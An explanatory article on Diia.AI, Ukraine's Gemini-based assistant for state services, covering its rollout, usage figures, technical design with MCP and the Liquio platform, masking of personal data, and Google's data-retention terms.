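# Diia.AI: Ukraine's AI agent for state services, from web portal to mobile app

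## Diia and the assistant on its web portal, 2020 to spring 2026

Diia is the Ukrainian state's platform for digital documents and public services. The Ministry of Digital Transformation runs it as a mobile app and a web portal. Since September 2025 Diia has included an AI assistant, Diia.AI. People type a request into a chat, and the assistant explains which service they need and how to get it, shows them some of the state's records on them, or orders a small number of official documents for them. It runs on Gemini, Google's family of language models. For its first eight months, the assistant was available only on the portal.

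### The app, the portal and the registers

Diia means "action" in Ukrainian and also abbreviates the phrase "the state and me". Mamediieva, who teaches public policy at Georgetown University, traces the platform to President Volodymyr Zelenskyy's idea of a "state in a smartphone". The government set up the ministry in 2019 under Mykhailo Fedorov, and Diia followed in 2020. It gave Ukrainians a digital driving licence and a digital passport with the same legal force as the printed one. After Russia's full-scale invasion in 2022, the ministry added services that let displaced people register and apply for aid, and let owners of damaged property claim compensation. The ministry later made damaged homes its favourite example of how an AI assistant might help.

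People carry their documents in the app, which supported 33 kinds by the autumn of 2025, according to Digital State UA's *Diia Reaches 23 Million Users*. In May 2026 the app offered a little over 30 services and the portal more than 125, according to razomua.media's *Every second adult Ukrainian in the app*. But the app has far more users. *What every government can learn from Ukraine's AI-powered public services*, by the deputy minister Valeriia Koval, gives totals for that month of over 24 million for the app and more than 7 million for the portal. In October 2025 the ministry reported 6 million portal users a year and over 22 million on mobile. Launching the assistant on the portal therefore meant trying it on the smaller audience.

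In 2023, Diia counted app users as the number of distinct taxpayer numbers that had logged in at least once, according to an interview in AIN's *How Diia was created* (2023). That total was then 19.4 million. Portal accounts, then over 4 million, were counted separately, so a person with both the app and a portal account appeared in both counts. Because such a total can only grow, a survey is a better guide to recent use. A survey for 2025, which the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) commissioned from the Kyiv International Institute of Sociology with the ministry as a partner, found that 59% of Ukrainians used government e-services, and that 48% of those who had used public services had done so through Diia.

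Diia gets most of what it shows users from Ukraine's state registers, which are separate databases of official records on residents, taxpayers, property, businesses and so on. The ministry says that Diia stores no personal data and pulls it from the registers at the moment of a request. It repeated this in Babel's *There were no leaks from Diia*, when it denied that a file circulating online had come from the platform. In Ukrinform's *Personal data of Diia gov't e-services app users inaccessible to third parties*, a ministry official called Diia a "gateway" that establishes who the user is and then queries the register. The queries travel over Trembita, a state data-exchange system that the European Commission describes as the single obligatory channel between public information systems.

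The assistant's first service was the income certificate, which a bank or benefits office may want as proof of what someone earned. The tax service keeps a register of incomes paid and taxes withheld, and issues the certificate as an extract under its own electronic seal. People had been ordering these certificates on the portal long before AI was involved, including 381,500 between January and mid-April 2025, according to the State Tax Service's *More than 380 thousand citizens received income certificates through the Diia* (2025).

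### Chatbot, agent and help desk

A conventional government chatbot only gives advice. Someone who asks it for an income certificate gets an explanation or a link, and must then find and submit the form. An AI agent is a language model connected to other software that lets it take the action as well. Apolitical's *Diia.AI*, a case study published on a network for public servants, distinguishes the assistant from a chatbot on the grounds that it has a live link to government systems and can complete a transaction for the citizen. Fedorov made the same distinction in *Diia.AI*, the opinion piece he wrote for the launch as minister of digital transformation.

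The Ministry of Digital Transformation has also used a stricter definition of an agent. Its *Delegate the routine to AI* (2026), which introduced a guide to using AI safely, says that an assistant performs only the tasks a person explicitly requests, while an agent works autonomously and can take on tasks without constant human input. The portal's Diia.AI waited for a request and then carried it out, so by this definition it was an assistant, which is what the ministry called it there. It was an agent, as Fedorov called it, only in the broader sense of a model that can act.

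Diia has another AI system, a support consultant that answers messages to its help desk, and reports regularly confuse it with Diia.AI. The consultant launched in June 2025, almost three months before Diia.AI, in the help desk's chats on Telegram, Viber and Facebook Messenger. In *More than half of the requests in "Diia" are already processed*, Medvedok described it as a ChatGPT-based tool that drew its answers from an internal knowledge base. It initially covered about 45 services, enough for about 65% of support requests. The consultant replies first to every message. UNN's *AI consultant processed 90% of requests in Diia without operator involvement* explains that it asks at the end whether it has solved the problem, and passes unusual cases to a human operator. UNN adds that it runs on Microsoft's Azure cloud, whereas Diia.AI uses Google's. The operators have their own AI tool, which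 drafts replies for them to send or edit.

In June 2025, its first month, the support consultant closed 52% of requests without staff, a little over 27,000. By that autumn, Fedorov was reporting 85% and more than half a million dialogues, according to dev.ua's *AI consultant "Diia" independently conducted over 500,000 dialogues with citizens*. For July, he reported 198,164 closed requests out of 251,627, or 79%. The same article gives only 27,800 July requests as closed without an operator, but that number is so close to the June total that it probably belongs to June. The share of cases in which users found all operators busy fell from 5–7% to less than 0.01%.

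Over the winter, the share reached 90% across more than 165 services. In February 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A year of AI-driven transformation* (2026) gave the share as "more than 90%" and the response time as about five seconds. The ministry raised the share to over 95% on 3 August 2026.

All of these percentages describe conversations that ended without a member of staff. They don't measure how often the answers were right, and a user who gave up halfway may well have counted as a closed request. UNN reported a million dialogues, but the ministry changed this in its February review to more than a million Ukrainians helped, although one person can open several dialogues.

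The help desk's figures are sometimes attributed to Diia.AI. Komersant Ukrainian's *Ukraine launches state AI on Google Gemini* credited Diia.AI with closing 85% of citizens' requests, which was the help desk's number. The Ministry of Digital Transformation has also been unclear. Its *One correct prompt instead of hours of routine work* (2026) attributes the 95% to "Diia's AI assistant", which almost certainly means the support consultant. The February review gave the two systems separate entries and totals. Diia also distinguished them on the day Diia.AI opened, announcing that the new assistant would give advice and ready-made services while the support team continued to deal with users' problems, according to dev.ua's *Say 'Hello' to 'Diia.AI'*.

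### From the May announcement to the September launch

Fedorov announced the assistant in May 2025 at DOU Day, a conference for Ukraine's IT industry. He said people had grown so used to ChatGPT and Gemini that they now wondered how to use anything that looked different. In *Diia will have an AI assistant for services* (2025), the Ministry of Digital Transformation promised a beta test on the portal in June. The assistant would supply certificates, tell users whether they needed a particular document abroad and find the nearest administrative service centre. Later it would take requests by voice and handle a service from start to finish. Fedorov gave the example of a user who writes "A rocket hit my house". The AI would work out that the person needs eRestoration, the state's compensation scheme for damaged housing.

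June passed with only the support consultant available. Diia.AI opened on 1 September, the day Fedorov and his team presented it to Zelenskyy. In the President of Ukraine's *The Ministry of Digital Transformation Team Presented New Digital Service Projects* (2025), Fedorov said that the assistant would be available around the clock and would "soon" be in the app too. The ministry promoted it as the first of its kind in the world and released it as an open beta, a public test of an unfinished product.

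Users clicked on Diia.AI above the portal's search bar, logged in and typed a message. The login identified whose records to fetch for a certificate or a register look-up. The assistant was deliberately limited to a narrow range of subjects, and Diia warned users that it would not suggest a name for their cat or a recipe for tom yum soup. After each reply, users could mark the answer "effective" or "ineffective", and choosing "ineffective" opened a form where they could explain why. Fedorov wrote that the team used these responses to tune the assistant. He also warned that two people asking the same question might get different answers, since the model composes each reply afresh.

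At launch the assistant had three functions, and they differed a good deal in how much work they took off the user's hands.

The assistant's broadest function was guidance. It could explain, step by step, how to obtain any service on the portal, such as selling a car through Diia or registering as a sole trader. It could also help business owners choose a grant on Diia.Business, the platform's site for entrepreneurs. In October 2025 the Ministry of Digital Transformation put the range at over 200 public services (*Uniting with Global Tech Leaders for AI Development*, 2025). By March 2026 it was citing more than 150 on the portal. The higher figure may include services outside the portal.

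Matching was for people who knew their problem but not the name of the service that could help. If a user described a damaged house, the assistant would suggest eRestoration and explain how to submit photographs and send an application to the commission that handles claims. This was less than Fedorov had outlined in May, because the owner still had to complete the procedure.

Besides giving advice, the assistant could deliver one service in the chat, an income certificate. A user who wrote "I need an income certificate" would get an email when the document was ready in their portal account. Users did not have to fill in a form, because Diia's systems completed the application.

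### Why the income certificate came first, and what followed it

Dmytro Ovcharenko, technical director of the Ministry of Digital Transformation's AI centre, said in October 2025 that 20 services accounted for 70% of all requests on Diia. The team therefore planned to begin with the ten most popular, according to the ministry's *Our goal is to launch AI in the Diia app* (2025). Apolitical reports that the developers redesigned each chosen service around how a person might naturally ask for it. With demand this concentrated, an assistant that covers only a few popular services can still be useful to many people.

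Popularity alone does not fully explain the choice of the income certificate. Komersant Ukrainian's *More than 37 million requests in a year*, citing the ministry, lists the portal's three leading services at the beginning of 2025 as a winter support payment, the extract confirming a place of residence and the record of pension insurance contributions. The income certificate was not among them, but it was easy to automate. Unlike a claim for a bombed house, it uses data from a single tax register, requires no attachments from the applicant and does not need an official to weigh the merits of the case.

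Kyrychenko (2025), in *New Diia.AI tool brings artificial intelligence help to Ukraine's e-government portal*, quoted Fedorov's promise of five more services "very soon". The ministry said it would extend the list by the end of the year, but it did not do so on the portal. In March 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation's *A global case study from Google* (2026) still named the income certificate as the only service users could order by chat. Koval described the portal the same way in May, after the assistant had reached the app.

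What did grow was the set of registers that the assistant could consult. A look-up tells people what the state has on file about them, without issuing a certificate. Diia had mentioned checks on property and business data at the launch. By 22 December 2025, when Kitsoft, the company that built the portal's underlying software, described the system in the IT Ukraine Association's *Diia.AI* (2025), the list had four entries:

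- whether the person is a registered entrepreneur, and with what status
- the tax group to which their business belongs
- real estate or land in their name
- their pension and insurance record

Kitsoft expected to add more as the ministry connected further registers. For a sole trader who wants to check a tax group, this may be as useful as a certificate. It is still far from the single point of access to all public services that Fedorov described at the launch.

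### The first three months of use

dev.ua's *Let's make Ukraine an AI-friendly state* reported the first-day figures that Fedorov published. The assistant had 4,364 users, who sent 19,344 messages in 6,366 dialogues, or about three messages per dialogue. They ordered 425 income certificates, 23% of all those requested that day. The ministry has since rounded this to "a quarter". That is an impressive share for a first day, though launch publicity must have drawn many people who just wanted to see whether the assistant worked.

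After two weeks the assistant had 20,000 users and 64,000 messages. By 29 September it had more than 35,000 users, who had generated over 1,000 certificates, according to Glavnoe's *Diia.AI Becomes the World's First State AI Assistant* (2025). That is a low number compared with the first day. If the first day's 425 certificates were 23% of that day's orders, the portal was issuing about 1,850 a day and would have issued some 50,000 over the four weeks, of which 1,000 is 2%. This estimate is rough and may understate the assistant's share, because "over 1,000" is a minimum and Glavnoe ties it to the "first days of operation", so the count may have been older than the user total. Even so, it seems likely that the assistant's share fell after launch day and that most people who wanted an income certificate kept using the ordinary form.

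The same numbers suggest that the great majority of users came to ask something and used Diia.AI as an advisory chatbot with a good knowledge of the portal. On the first day there was one certificate for every ten users. By the end of the month, the published totals worked out to one for every 35.

Digital State UA's *Diia.AI Named Europe's Top GovTech Solution for Citizens*, a report of a European Commission award, said the assistant had passed 120,000 users by November. By early February 2026 the ministry claimed over 200,000. Neither figure came with an updated count of certificates. The only quality figure from this period is from Apolitical, which reports user satisfaction above 80% in the initial rollout but not how many people gave a rating or what they were asked. Apolitical's other headline results, a million hours saved each year and 30% fewer enquiries for staff, are projections.

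Demand exceeded the ministry's plans. Ovcharenko said in October that the team had expected 150,000 requests a month on the portal but already saw the number heading for 300,000. That is more than double the rate of messages in the first fortnight, so either use had accelerated or a "request" is a different unit from a message. He was worried about the app. If a quarter of its 22 million users tried the assistant, he said, the load would be enormous, and he listed the work still to do: scaling the architecture, connecting the registers and, above all, security. The ministry did not open Diia.AI in the app until 14 May 2026, when it launched with residence certificates and traffic fines (Ministry of Digital Transformation, *Diia.AI on mobile*, 2026).

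## How a chat message becomes an official document

When a user asks Diia.AI for a document such as an income certificate, Google's language model interprets the message and writes the replies. Conventional software, much of which the portal already had, handles the other steps.

Most of the public detail about this software comes from an article by Kitsoft, which built the assistant's technical base with the ministry. Digital State UA ran the same article and credited it to an industry group, the GovTech Alliance of Ukraine, so the two versions count as one source. Kitsoft is describing its own product, but its account is more specific than the ministry's announcements and agrees with them on the main points.

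### From login to delivery

The user logs in to the portal and consents to the exchange. After that, the user does not have to type a name or taxpayer number, and the language model can interpret the request without either.

A guardrail then checks the message for harmful or suspicious content, and Diia's software removes personal details. In one of Kitsoft's examples, Gemini receives only "the user wants to open a business". Gemini has to work out what the person is asking for. This is easy with "I need an income certificate", which names the service, but would be harder with "my bank wants to know what I earn". The problem hardly arises on the portal's ordinary pages, where users choose the service themselves.

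Diia.AI uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to give Gemini a description of each service it can order, including the inputs the service needs and the result the system should return. The AI company Anthropic published MCP in 2024 as a standard way of describing software tools to language models. An entry for the income certificate might explain in a sentence what the document is, then list the period it should cover as an input and an application number as the result.

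When a request matches one of these descriptions, the model writes a short structured instruction that names the service and fills in the inputs. Other software reads the instruction and carries it out, so the model never opens the tax register itself.

Kitsoft built this other software as a service layer on top of Liquio, its low-code platform, which lets developers assemble a service largely from ready-made parts, such as forms and register queries. Services on Liquio have a standard structure, so the platform already holds the sequence of steps for each one, and the service layer lets the assistant start that sequence. It creates an application for the certificate, much as users do when they fill in the form.

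Diia's system then retrieves the data and generates the document. Kitsoft does not say how the system connects to the register, but it presumably uses Trembita, the state's data-exchange system. "Generates" may overstate Diia's role, since the tax service supplies the figures and seals the certificate.

Finally, the certificate appears in the user's account. Fedorov mentioned only an email notification, but Kitsoft says the user also receives the document itself by email, which would put a copy of their income record outside Diia.

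A register look-up takes fewer steps. If a user asks which tax group their business belongs to, Gemini writes a reply without having the answer, and Diia's software adds the user's data before displaying the reply. Because Gemini never receives the record, it cannot misquote it, but it also cannot explain why an entry seems wrong.

Kitsoft was describing the portal. When the Ministry of Digital Transformation announced the app version in May 2026, it credited Gemini and Google's cloud but didn't mention Liquio or MCP, so the app may connect to its services differently.

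### Liquio or Diia.Engine?

Accounts of Diia.AI differ on which platform it runs on. Kitsoft calls Liquio the foundation of the Diia portal and of several other state services, including eBaby, which serves parents of newborns, and the portal for veterans. Apolitical says the assistant is part of Diia.Engine, which it describes as national infrastructure connecting services from central government down to local authorities. The same case study later says that the developers connected the assistant to services already running on the "national low-code platform", which it does not name.

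Diia.Engine is also a low-code platform, so the two are easy to confuse. According to Digital State UA's *Diia.Engine recognized by the EU as a leading GovTech innovation*, government bodies use Diia.Engine to create registers and automate services, and it powers 54 systems in 25 agencies. The article does not connect it with Diia.AI.

Most likely, Liquio runs the portal and starts the applications, while Diia.Engine runs registers and services elsewhere in government. An assistant attached to Liquio could then draw data from a register built on Diia.Engine. Kitsoft is the better authority on what the assistant was attached to because it did the work, though it has a commercial interest in seeing Liquio credited. Apolitical, which used AI to help write its case study, gives no technical detail to support the alternative.

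Kitsoft built MCP into Liquio, created the service layer, connected the services and tested the assistant. It had spent two years on AI research and development before the ministry's project. This preparation helps explain how the ministry could announce an assistant in May 2025 and open it in September without rebuilding its systems.

To add a service to the chat, developers still have to describe it for MCP, connect it and test it. In *Houston, We Have a Hallucination*, a conference talk about building Diia.AI, Ovcharenko listed "complex legacy government registries" among the difficulties. According to dev.ua's *Social engineering is more dangerous than DDoS*, the ministry found that testing AI assistants takes four times the resources of developing them. This work may partly explain why the portal's assistant still offered only one certificate in the spring of 2026.

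### Diia's servers, Google's cloud and the version of Gemini

According to Fedorov, Diia.AI runs partly on the state's own servers, inside Diia's secure perimeter, and partly in Google's cloud. The Ministry of Digital Transformation says all sensitive information stays inside that perimeter, which would include register data and finished certificates. Gemini runs on Vertex AI, the cloud platform that lets organisations use Google's models in their own software. In March 2026 the ministry described a "gateway" that separates the user from the model.

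Diia removes personal details from a message before sending it to Google's servers, then adds the user's own data to the reply where needed. In Google's *A Vision for AI in Government* (2025), Fedorov said that governments would not embrace AI without confidentiality and local control. Under this arrangement, Ukraine controls the records and the issuing of documents, while Google controls the model. If Vertex AI failed, the chat would presumably stop working, but people could still order certificates through the portal's ordinary form.

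Diia.AI launched with Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the Gemini models that Google designs for speed and low cost. A newer version, 2.5 Flash, had become generally available on Vertex AI in June, more than two months before Diia.AI opened (Gelman, 2025, *Gemini momentum continues with launch of 2.5 Flash-Lite*). With testing as expensive as the ministry says, a team close to launch had good reason to keep the model it had already tested.

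The assistant almost certainly now runs on a later version than Gemini 2.0 Flash. Firebase, Google's platform for app developers, told users that Google would retire 2.0 Flash on 1 June 2026, after first giving the date as 3 March. The OECD's database of AI policies still listed 2.0 Flash after an analyst updated the entry on 13 April, but that entry closely follows Fedorov's launch article and may have been out of date.

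By then the ministry had stopped giving a version number, writing "Gemini Flash" in March and only "Gemini" in May. Google has since released Gemini 3.6 Flash, according to Delo.ua's *Google Updates Its Light Gemini Models* (2026), so there are several possible successors. The ministry has not said which one Diia.AI uses.

A new version of the model may interpret the same message differently or choose another service, so developers have to repeat at least some of their tests. The early quality figures are also limited evidence of how the assistant performs today. The satisfaction score of over 80%, for example, came from the initial rollout, when a different model wrote the replies. A larger change may follow if the ministry moves the assistant to Siaivo, the Ukrainian language model that InternetUA's *From "Diia" to "Mriia"* (2026) describes as a future basis for Diia.AI.

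### What "fine-tuned" probably means

Fedorov wrote that the developers had "further fine-tuned" Gemini on Ukraine's digital infrastructure, including the services of Diia, Diia.Business and the learning platform Diia.Education. The OECD's entry repeats this claim. In machine learning, fine-tuning means training an existing model on additional examples, which changes the weights that determine its output. If the developers did this, Diia.AI would run on a modified version of Gemini, with some knowledge of Ukrainian services stored in its weights.

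Ovcharenko's description suggests a different method. He said the team used "a RAG-based approach to fight misinformation". In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software searches a collection of reference texts for the passages that seem most relevant to a question and sends them to the model along with the question. The model uses those passages to write its answer, and its weights don't change.

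With retrieval, staff can edit the reference text when the rules for selling a car through Diia change, and the next answer can reflect the new rule. If the model relied on fine-tuning alone, the old rule might persist until developers trained it again. Retrieval also makes a wrong answer easier to investigate, because developers can check whether the reference text was out of date, the search picked the wrong passage, or the model misread the right one.

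Fedorov's phrase probably means supplying reference text. Ovcharenko, the ministry's technical lead on AI, named a specific method to an audience of engineers. Fedorov was writing for the general public and used the same verb loosely elsewhere in the article, saying that the team would "fine-tune the assistant" with users' ratings, which could mean anything from rewriting an instruction to retraining the model.

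He also called the assistant "continuously learning". Yet *Ukrainian cyber resilience in focus* (2026), by the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine, states that the model does not store user data. Both statements can be true if "learning" means that staff read feedback and improve the system.

Fedorov also likened the assistant to a well-read expert who draws on everything learned in training, rather than to a static encyclopedia. This comparison fits less well with retrieval. Taken literally, it would be a poor way to run a government service, because a general model may have learned outdated rules or those of another country.

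The developers may have used both methods, for example by fine-tuning the model on well-written replies and retrieving the facts from reference texts. When Google retired 2.0 Flash, they could have kept the reference texts but would have had to repeat the fine-tuning, because it applies to a particular model.

### Why the same question can get different answers

Fedorov said the assistant's answers differ because it is sensitive to wording and context. This explains why two people get different replies if they phrase a question differently, or if one of them mentioned a damaged house earlier in the chat. But even the same message in the same context can produce different replies because of how language models generate text.

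A model builds its reply from small units, each a word or part of a word. At every step it calculates a probability for each possible next unit, and the software usually picks one at random according to those probabilities. If a unit has a 20% probability, the software picks it about one time in five. Each choice changes the probabilities for the next, so two replies that start with the same sentence may then give different details. Developers can reduce the randomness to make the answers more uniform.

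Much of this variation affects only the phrasing. It matters more when a request is vague and two services seem about equally suitable, since one user may then hear about a compensation scheme that another does not. The variation does not affect the certificate, because Liquio follows a fixed sequence once the application has started, and the same register entry should produce the same income figures however the assistant worded its reply.

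### Where errors can arise

Both Gemini and the assistant's guardrail can misjudge a message. In *Defence-in-Depth*, a talk about the assistant's security, Holomb described a guardrail in which fast machine-learning classifiers handle most messages and a language model examines the more difficult ones. Once the application starts, fixed software takes over.

| Step | What performs it | Possible error |
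|---|---|---|
| Screening the message | Guardrail | It blocks a harmless request or misses a manipulative one |
| Identifying the service | Gemini | It selects the wrong service |
| Filling in the inputs | Gemini, through MCP | It enters the wrong details, such as the period covered |
| Starting the application | Service layer on Liquio | The application fails or stalls |
| Retrieving the data | Diia's system and the register | The register is unavailable or contains a mistake |
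| Delivering the document | Diia's system | The document arrives late or not at all |
| Giving advice | Gemini | It misstates a rule or invents one |

Because of this division of work, the model cannot write a salary into a certificate, so a bank can trust a certificate ordered by chat as much as one ordered with the form. If the amount is wrong, the error probably comes from the tax register, perhaps because an employer reported the wrong sum, and a certificate ordered with the form would contain the same error.

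The model might order a certificate that has accurate figures but is wrong for the user's purpose, such as an income certificate for someone who needs a pension record. Neither Fedorov nor Kitsoft mentions asking the user to confirm the order before the application is submitted. This hardly matters for an income certificate, because the user can order another document, but it would matter much more for registration as a sole trader, which brings tax obligations. Kitsoft gives such registration as an example of what the assistant can start through MCP, although the chat did not yet offer it.

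Advice carries a greater risk of error. When the assistant explains how to claim compensation for a damaged house, the user reads text generated by the model, and no register entry guarantees that it is correct. Ovcharenko named "unpredictable LLM hallucinations", false statements that a language model presents as fact, among the problems his team had to tackle. Retrieval makes them less likely, but the model can still misstate a passage or fill in missing information incorrectly.

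The early figures suggest that most people used the assistant for advice, so this weakness affects its main use. Kitsoft says it tested all the assistant's operating scenarios. That is believable for a single certificate with a fixed sequence of steps, but no team could test every question people might ask about more than 150 services.

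## Keeping personal data out of Gemini, and users' attempts to break the assistant

An ordinary form on the Diia portal asks for a name, an address and a tax number in separate fields, so the software can identify each detail by its field. In a chat, people can type these details anywhere in a message. Diia sends part of what they type to Google's servers, but the ministry says that this part contains no personal data. To keep it out, Diia relies on masking, in which software removes, replaces or encodes personal details before a request reaches the language model.

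### Masking an invented message

Suppose a user named Olena Kovalenko logs in and types: "I'm Olena Kovalenko, tax number 1234567890. A rocket damaged my flat at 12 Sadova Street, Poltava. How do I claim compensation?" She did not need to give her name or tax number, but many people would introduce themselves to a government office this way.

Masking software would search the message for personal details. The tax number is easy to spot because Ukrainian tax numbers have ten digits. Names and addresses are harder, so developers often train a small model to recognise them from the surrounding words. Diia could also compare the message with its records on Olena. The software would then replace each detail with a neutral label and keep a list inside Diia of what the labels stand for.

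Gemini would receive something like "I'm person_1, tax number tax_1. A rocket damaged my flat at address_1. How do I claim compensation?" From this, Gemini could work out that Olena needs eRestoration, and it might reply that person_1 should apply there and upload photographs of the damage at address_1. Diia's software would look up both labels, put the name and address back, and show Olena the reply. Her tax number would stay on the list because the reply didn't include its label.

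Commercial products work similarly. The automation company UiPath uses labels such as person_1 and email_1, and its *PII masking* calls the technique pseudonymisation. It is less certain that Diia does exactly this, because published accounts of its masking disagree.

### Removed, replaced or encrypted?

Kitsoft describes "complete removal" of personal data, with only the essence of the request going to Gemini. For Olena, that might be "the user wants compensation for a damaged flat". Deleting three details from her message would not produce that sentence. Something inside Diia would have to interpret the message and rewrite it before it reached Gemini. Kitsoft mentions no second model that could do this, so its examples are probably simplified.

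According to Apolitical, Diia uses a four-stage process that swaps identifying information for placeholders, then restores it inside government systems, as in Olena's example.

Oleksandr Bornyakov, the acting minister of digital transformation, gave the third description at the DOU Day conference, the day after the assistant reached the mobile app. In dev.ua's *People just sat there and attacked us*, he said that intermediary software "encrypts personal data", and that Diia sends the data to the AI in encoded form and decodes it when the response comes back. He said the ministry could not have launched the product without this.

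| Description | What Gemini would receive from Olena | Kind of data |
|---|---|---|
| Removal (Kitsoft) | A request for compensation, with no details of who or where | Anonymous, if nothing left in the text points to her |
| Placeholders (Apolitical) | Her message, with person_1, tax_1 and address_1 in place of the details | Pseudonymised |
| Encryption (Bornyakov, in dev.ua) | Her message, with three strings of meaningless characters in place of the details | Encrypted |

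Bornyakov was speaking to an audience and probably used "encrypt" loosely to mean replacing personal data with placeholders, which fits the sequence he described. Gemini could only copy an encrypted name into its reply, and one wrong character could make the name impossible to decode. Methods exist for computing on encrypted data, but they are very slow for large models, and nothing in his account suggests that Diia uses them.

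Placeholders are therefore the most likely method, but the evidence is thin because Apolitical wrote its case study with help from AI and Bornyakov was speaking informally. The procedure may also have changed between Kitsoft's description of the portal in December 2025 and Bornyakov's remarks about the app five months later.

EU data protection law, with which Ukraine plans to align its own, does not apply to truly anonymous data. Pseudonymised data remains personal data for Diia because Diia holds the list showing what each label stands for. It is also personal data for Google if Google could reasonably work out who the person is. Encryption protects personal data but does not make it anonymous, since anyone with the key can read it.

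The Ministry of Digital Transformation says that all sensitive information stays inside Diia's secure perimeter. Removing personal data completely is consistent with that statement. Replacing it with placeholders is also consistent, as long as the list matching placeholders to real data stays inside Diia and the rest of the message does not identify the person. Literal encryption is inconsistent with it, because the personal data would still leave the perimeter in encrypted form, even if Google had no key.

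The official promises also vary in scope. *Diia AI Assistant* (2025), an entry that Ukraine's contact point added to the OECD's policy database, says that data from state registers does not go to the cloud. This would be true even if Google received the address Olena typed, because it did not come from a register. By May 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation was saying that personal data does not enter the "public Gemini model", while repeating that it stays inside the perimeter.

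The word "public" may reflect a worry about training. According to Bornyakov, European partners and security experts most feared that Ukrainians' data would get into a language model and stay there permanently. Google could prevent that by never training on the messages, even if a few names reached its servers. It is harder to guarantee that the servers never receive a name, and that depends on how well the masking works.

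### What masking can miss

The European Commission offers an automatic anonymisation tool that can replace or obscure names, addresses, dates and other details. Its uses include complaints and requests for information, which are fairly similar to what people send to Diia.AI. The Commission says the tool works on a "best-effort basis" and that results vary with the language and the type of detail.

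Ukrainian poses several difficulties. Names change their endings depending on their grammatical role, so Olena may also appear as Oleny, Oleni or Olenu. Some names are also everyday words, such as Nadiia, which means "hope", and people typing quickly on a phone don't always capitalize them. Many people write in surzhyk, a mixture of Ukrainian and Russian. According to dev.ua, Ovcharenko told a technology conference in September 2025 that surzhyk made AI assistants harder to test and that very few people had expertise in testing them in Ukrainian.

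People can also give details in a form the software does not expect. A user might misspell a street, identify a house by the shop next to it or put spaces in a tax number. Developers can prepare for the common cases, but not for everything that millions of people might type.

A message can also identify someone without containing a name, an address or a number, which is a harder problem. "I'm the only vet in our village and my clinic burned down last Tuesday" would identify the writer to anyone who knows the area or reads the local news. Masking the village would help, but the profession and the date might still identify them. Long conversations add to the risk because messages that are harmless individually can together identify someone.

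Diia.Business, the platform's own site for entrepreneurs, defines personal data as any information relating to a natural person, with examples including personal interests, shopping history and health data. A question about a disability benefit relates to the person who asks it, even if the software has removed every name. Kitsoft would therefore find it hard to guarantee that Gemini works only with abstract requests, as the company claims, when people explain their circumstances at length. The assistant encourages them to do so by offering to match services to life situations.

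Stricter masking can make Gemini's answers less useful. If the software hides every place name, Gemini cannot identify which local programme applies or where the nearest service centre is. If it removes two people's names instead of replacing them with separate labels, Gemini may confuse the buyer of a car with the seller. Neither Kitsoft nor Bornyakov says how much context Diia removes. They also give no figure for how often the software misses a personal detail.

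According to UNN's *AI assistant launched on Diia portal in Ukraine*, the ministry also uses people's feedback to train the assistant. That feedback may need masking too, because someone explaining why an answer was "ineffective" may well repeat the personal situation that the assistant misunderstood. The accounts of masking cover only requests sent to Gemini.

### What Google may keep

If masking misses any personal data, Google's terms determine what happens to it. *Securing the Agentic Era* (Dooskin, 2026) reported in April that Vertex AI, the service that hosts Gemini for Diia.AI, was becoming part of the Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform, so the current terms appear under that name.

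Google promises not to train or fine-tune any AI model on a customer's data without the customer's permission or instruction. This promise appeared in Google Cloud's *Vertex AI and zero data retention* and was kept after the name change, in *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. It is a contractual commitment that addresses the main fear of Bornyakov's partners. The ministry can still have a model tuned on users' feedback, because the promise allows training on the customer's instruction.

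Even when Google does not train on customers' data, its platform by default temporarily stores (caches) what they send and what the model replies so that it can answer faster. Google keeps this copy in memory for up to 24 hours and does not share it with other customers. For some models, it also writes data derived from the messages to encrypted storage, with the same time limit. Customers can turn off all caching or only the encrypted storage.

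| What Google may keep | Time limit | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Cached messages and replies | 24 hours | By default, unless the customer turns caching off |
| Messages flagged as possible abuse | 90 days | Only for customers on Google's standard cloud terms |
| Queries for answers based on Google Search | 3 days | Only if the customer uses this feature |
| Messages and replies for answers based on Google Maps | 30 days | Only if the customer uses this feature |

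Google also offers an interface that stores whole conversations unless the developer turns this off. It is not known whether the ministry uses this interface or the search and map features. Full logging of requests and responses is off by default.

In February 2026, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine said that the model does not store user data or use it for further training. The training claim agrees with Google's terms. The storage claim is true of the model itself, because processing a request does not change its weights. It would be true of Google's whole platform only if the ministry had turned caching off and closed the other routes in the table, and the statement does not mention these settings. If masking works, the message Google holds for those 24 hours refers to the person as person_1.

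Google's abuse monitoring is especially relevant to Diia.AI because so many people have tried to break the assistant. According to Google Cloud's page on abuse monitoring, automatic classifiers look for signs that a customer is violating Google's policies. If they find something suspicious, Google may log the message, and authorised employees may read it. Google does not use these logs for training. Customers with a Google Cloud Master Agreement, a separately signed contract, are exempt from this logging by default. The ministry has not said in its announcements which contract it has.

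If Ukraine is on the standard terms, the messages Google employees are most likely to see are those from users who were trying to manipulate the assistant. Google can also suspend a customer that fails to deal with severe or repeated abuse. It seems unlikely to suspend a government it promotes as a showcase, but blocking attempts to manipulate the assistant inside Diia would protect both the assistant and the ministry's access to Gemini.

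Where Google processes the data depends on another setting. If the customer chooses a region, cached data and any logs of suspected abuse stay there. If the customer uses Google's global address, any region may handle the request and hold the cached copy. The ministry has not named a region in its announcements. It does not regard Google's cloud as unsafe in itself, and in the same February statement it said that moving government data there had protected the data from Russian missile strikes and cyberattacks.

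These settings would matter most if a child's details reached Gemini. Parents can order a child's residence certificate in the app's chat, and some will presumably type the child's name. The ministry's guide to AI agents cites OpenAI's recommendation that developers not process the data of children under 13 without first arranging zero data retention. The guide gives this as a reason for stricter rules wherever AI systems may deal with minors.

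### Terms of use and a privacy notice

That guide, *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026), also says that before launching an agent, an organisation should establish a legal basis for processing people's data and prepare a privacy notice. The notice should disclose the use of AI, any external models and any other organisations that process the data. Data policies should explain how people can limit their consent, have their data deleted and reach a human operator. When the Ministry of Digital Transformation introduced the guide in April 2026, it said it already applied these approaches and named Diia's assistant as an example.

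The ministry's announcements disclose the external model, naming Gemini, Vertex AI and Google. A privacy notice or terms of use specific to Diia.AI are hard to find, and the announcements of October 2025 and May 2026 mention neither. Kitsoft says that users consent to the exchange after logging in, but doesn't specify what they are consenting to. The assistant may have a notice that only logged-in users see, or it may rely on the portal's general notice.

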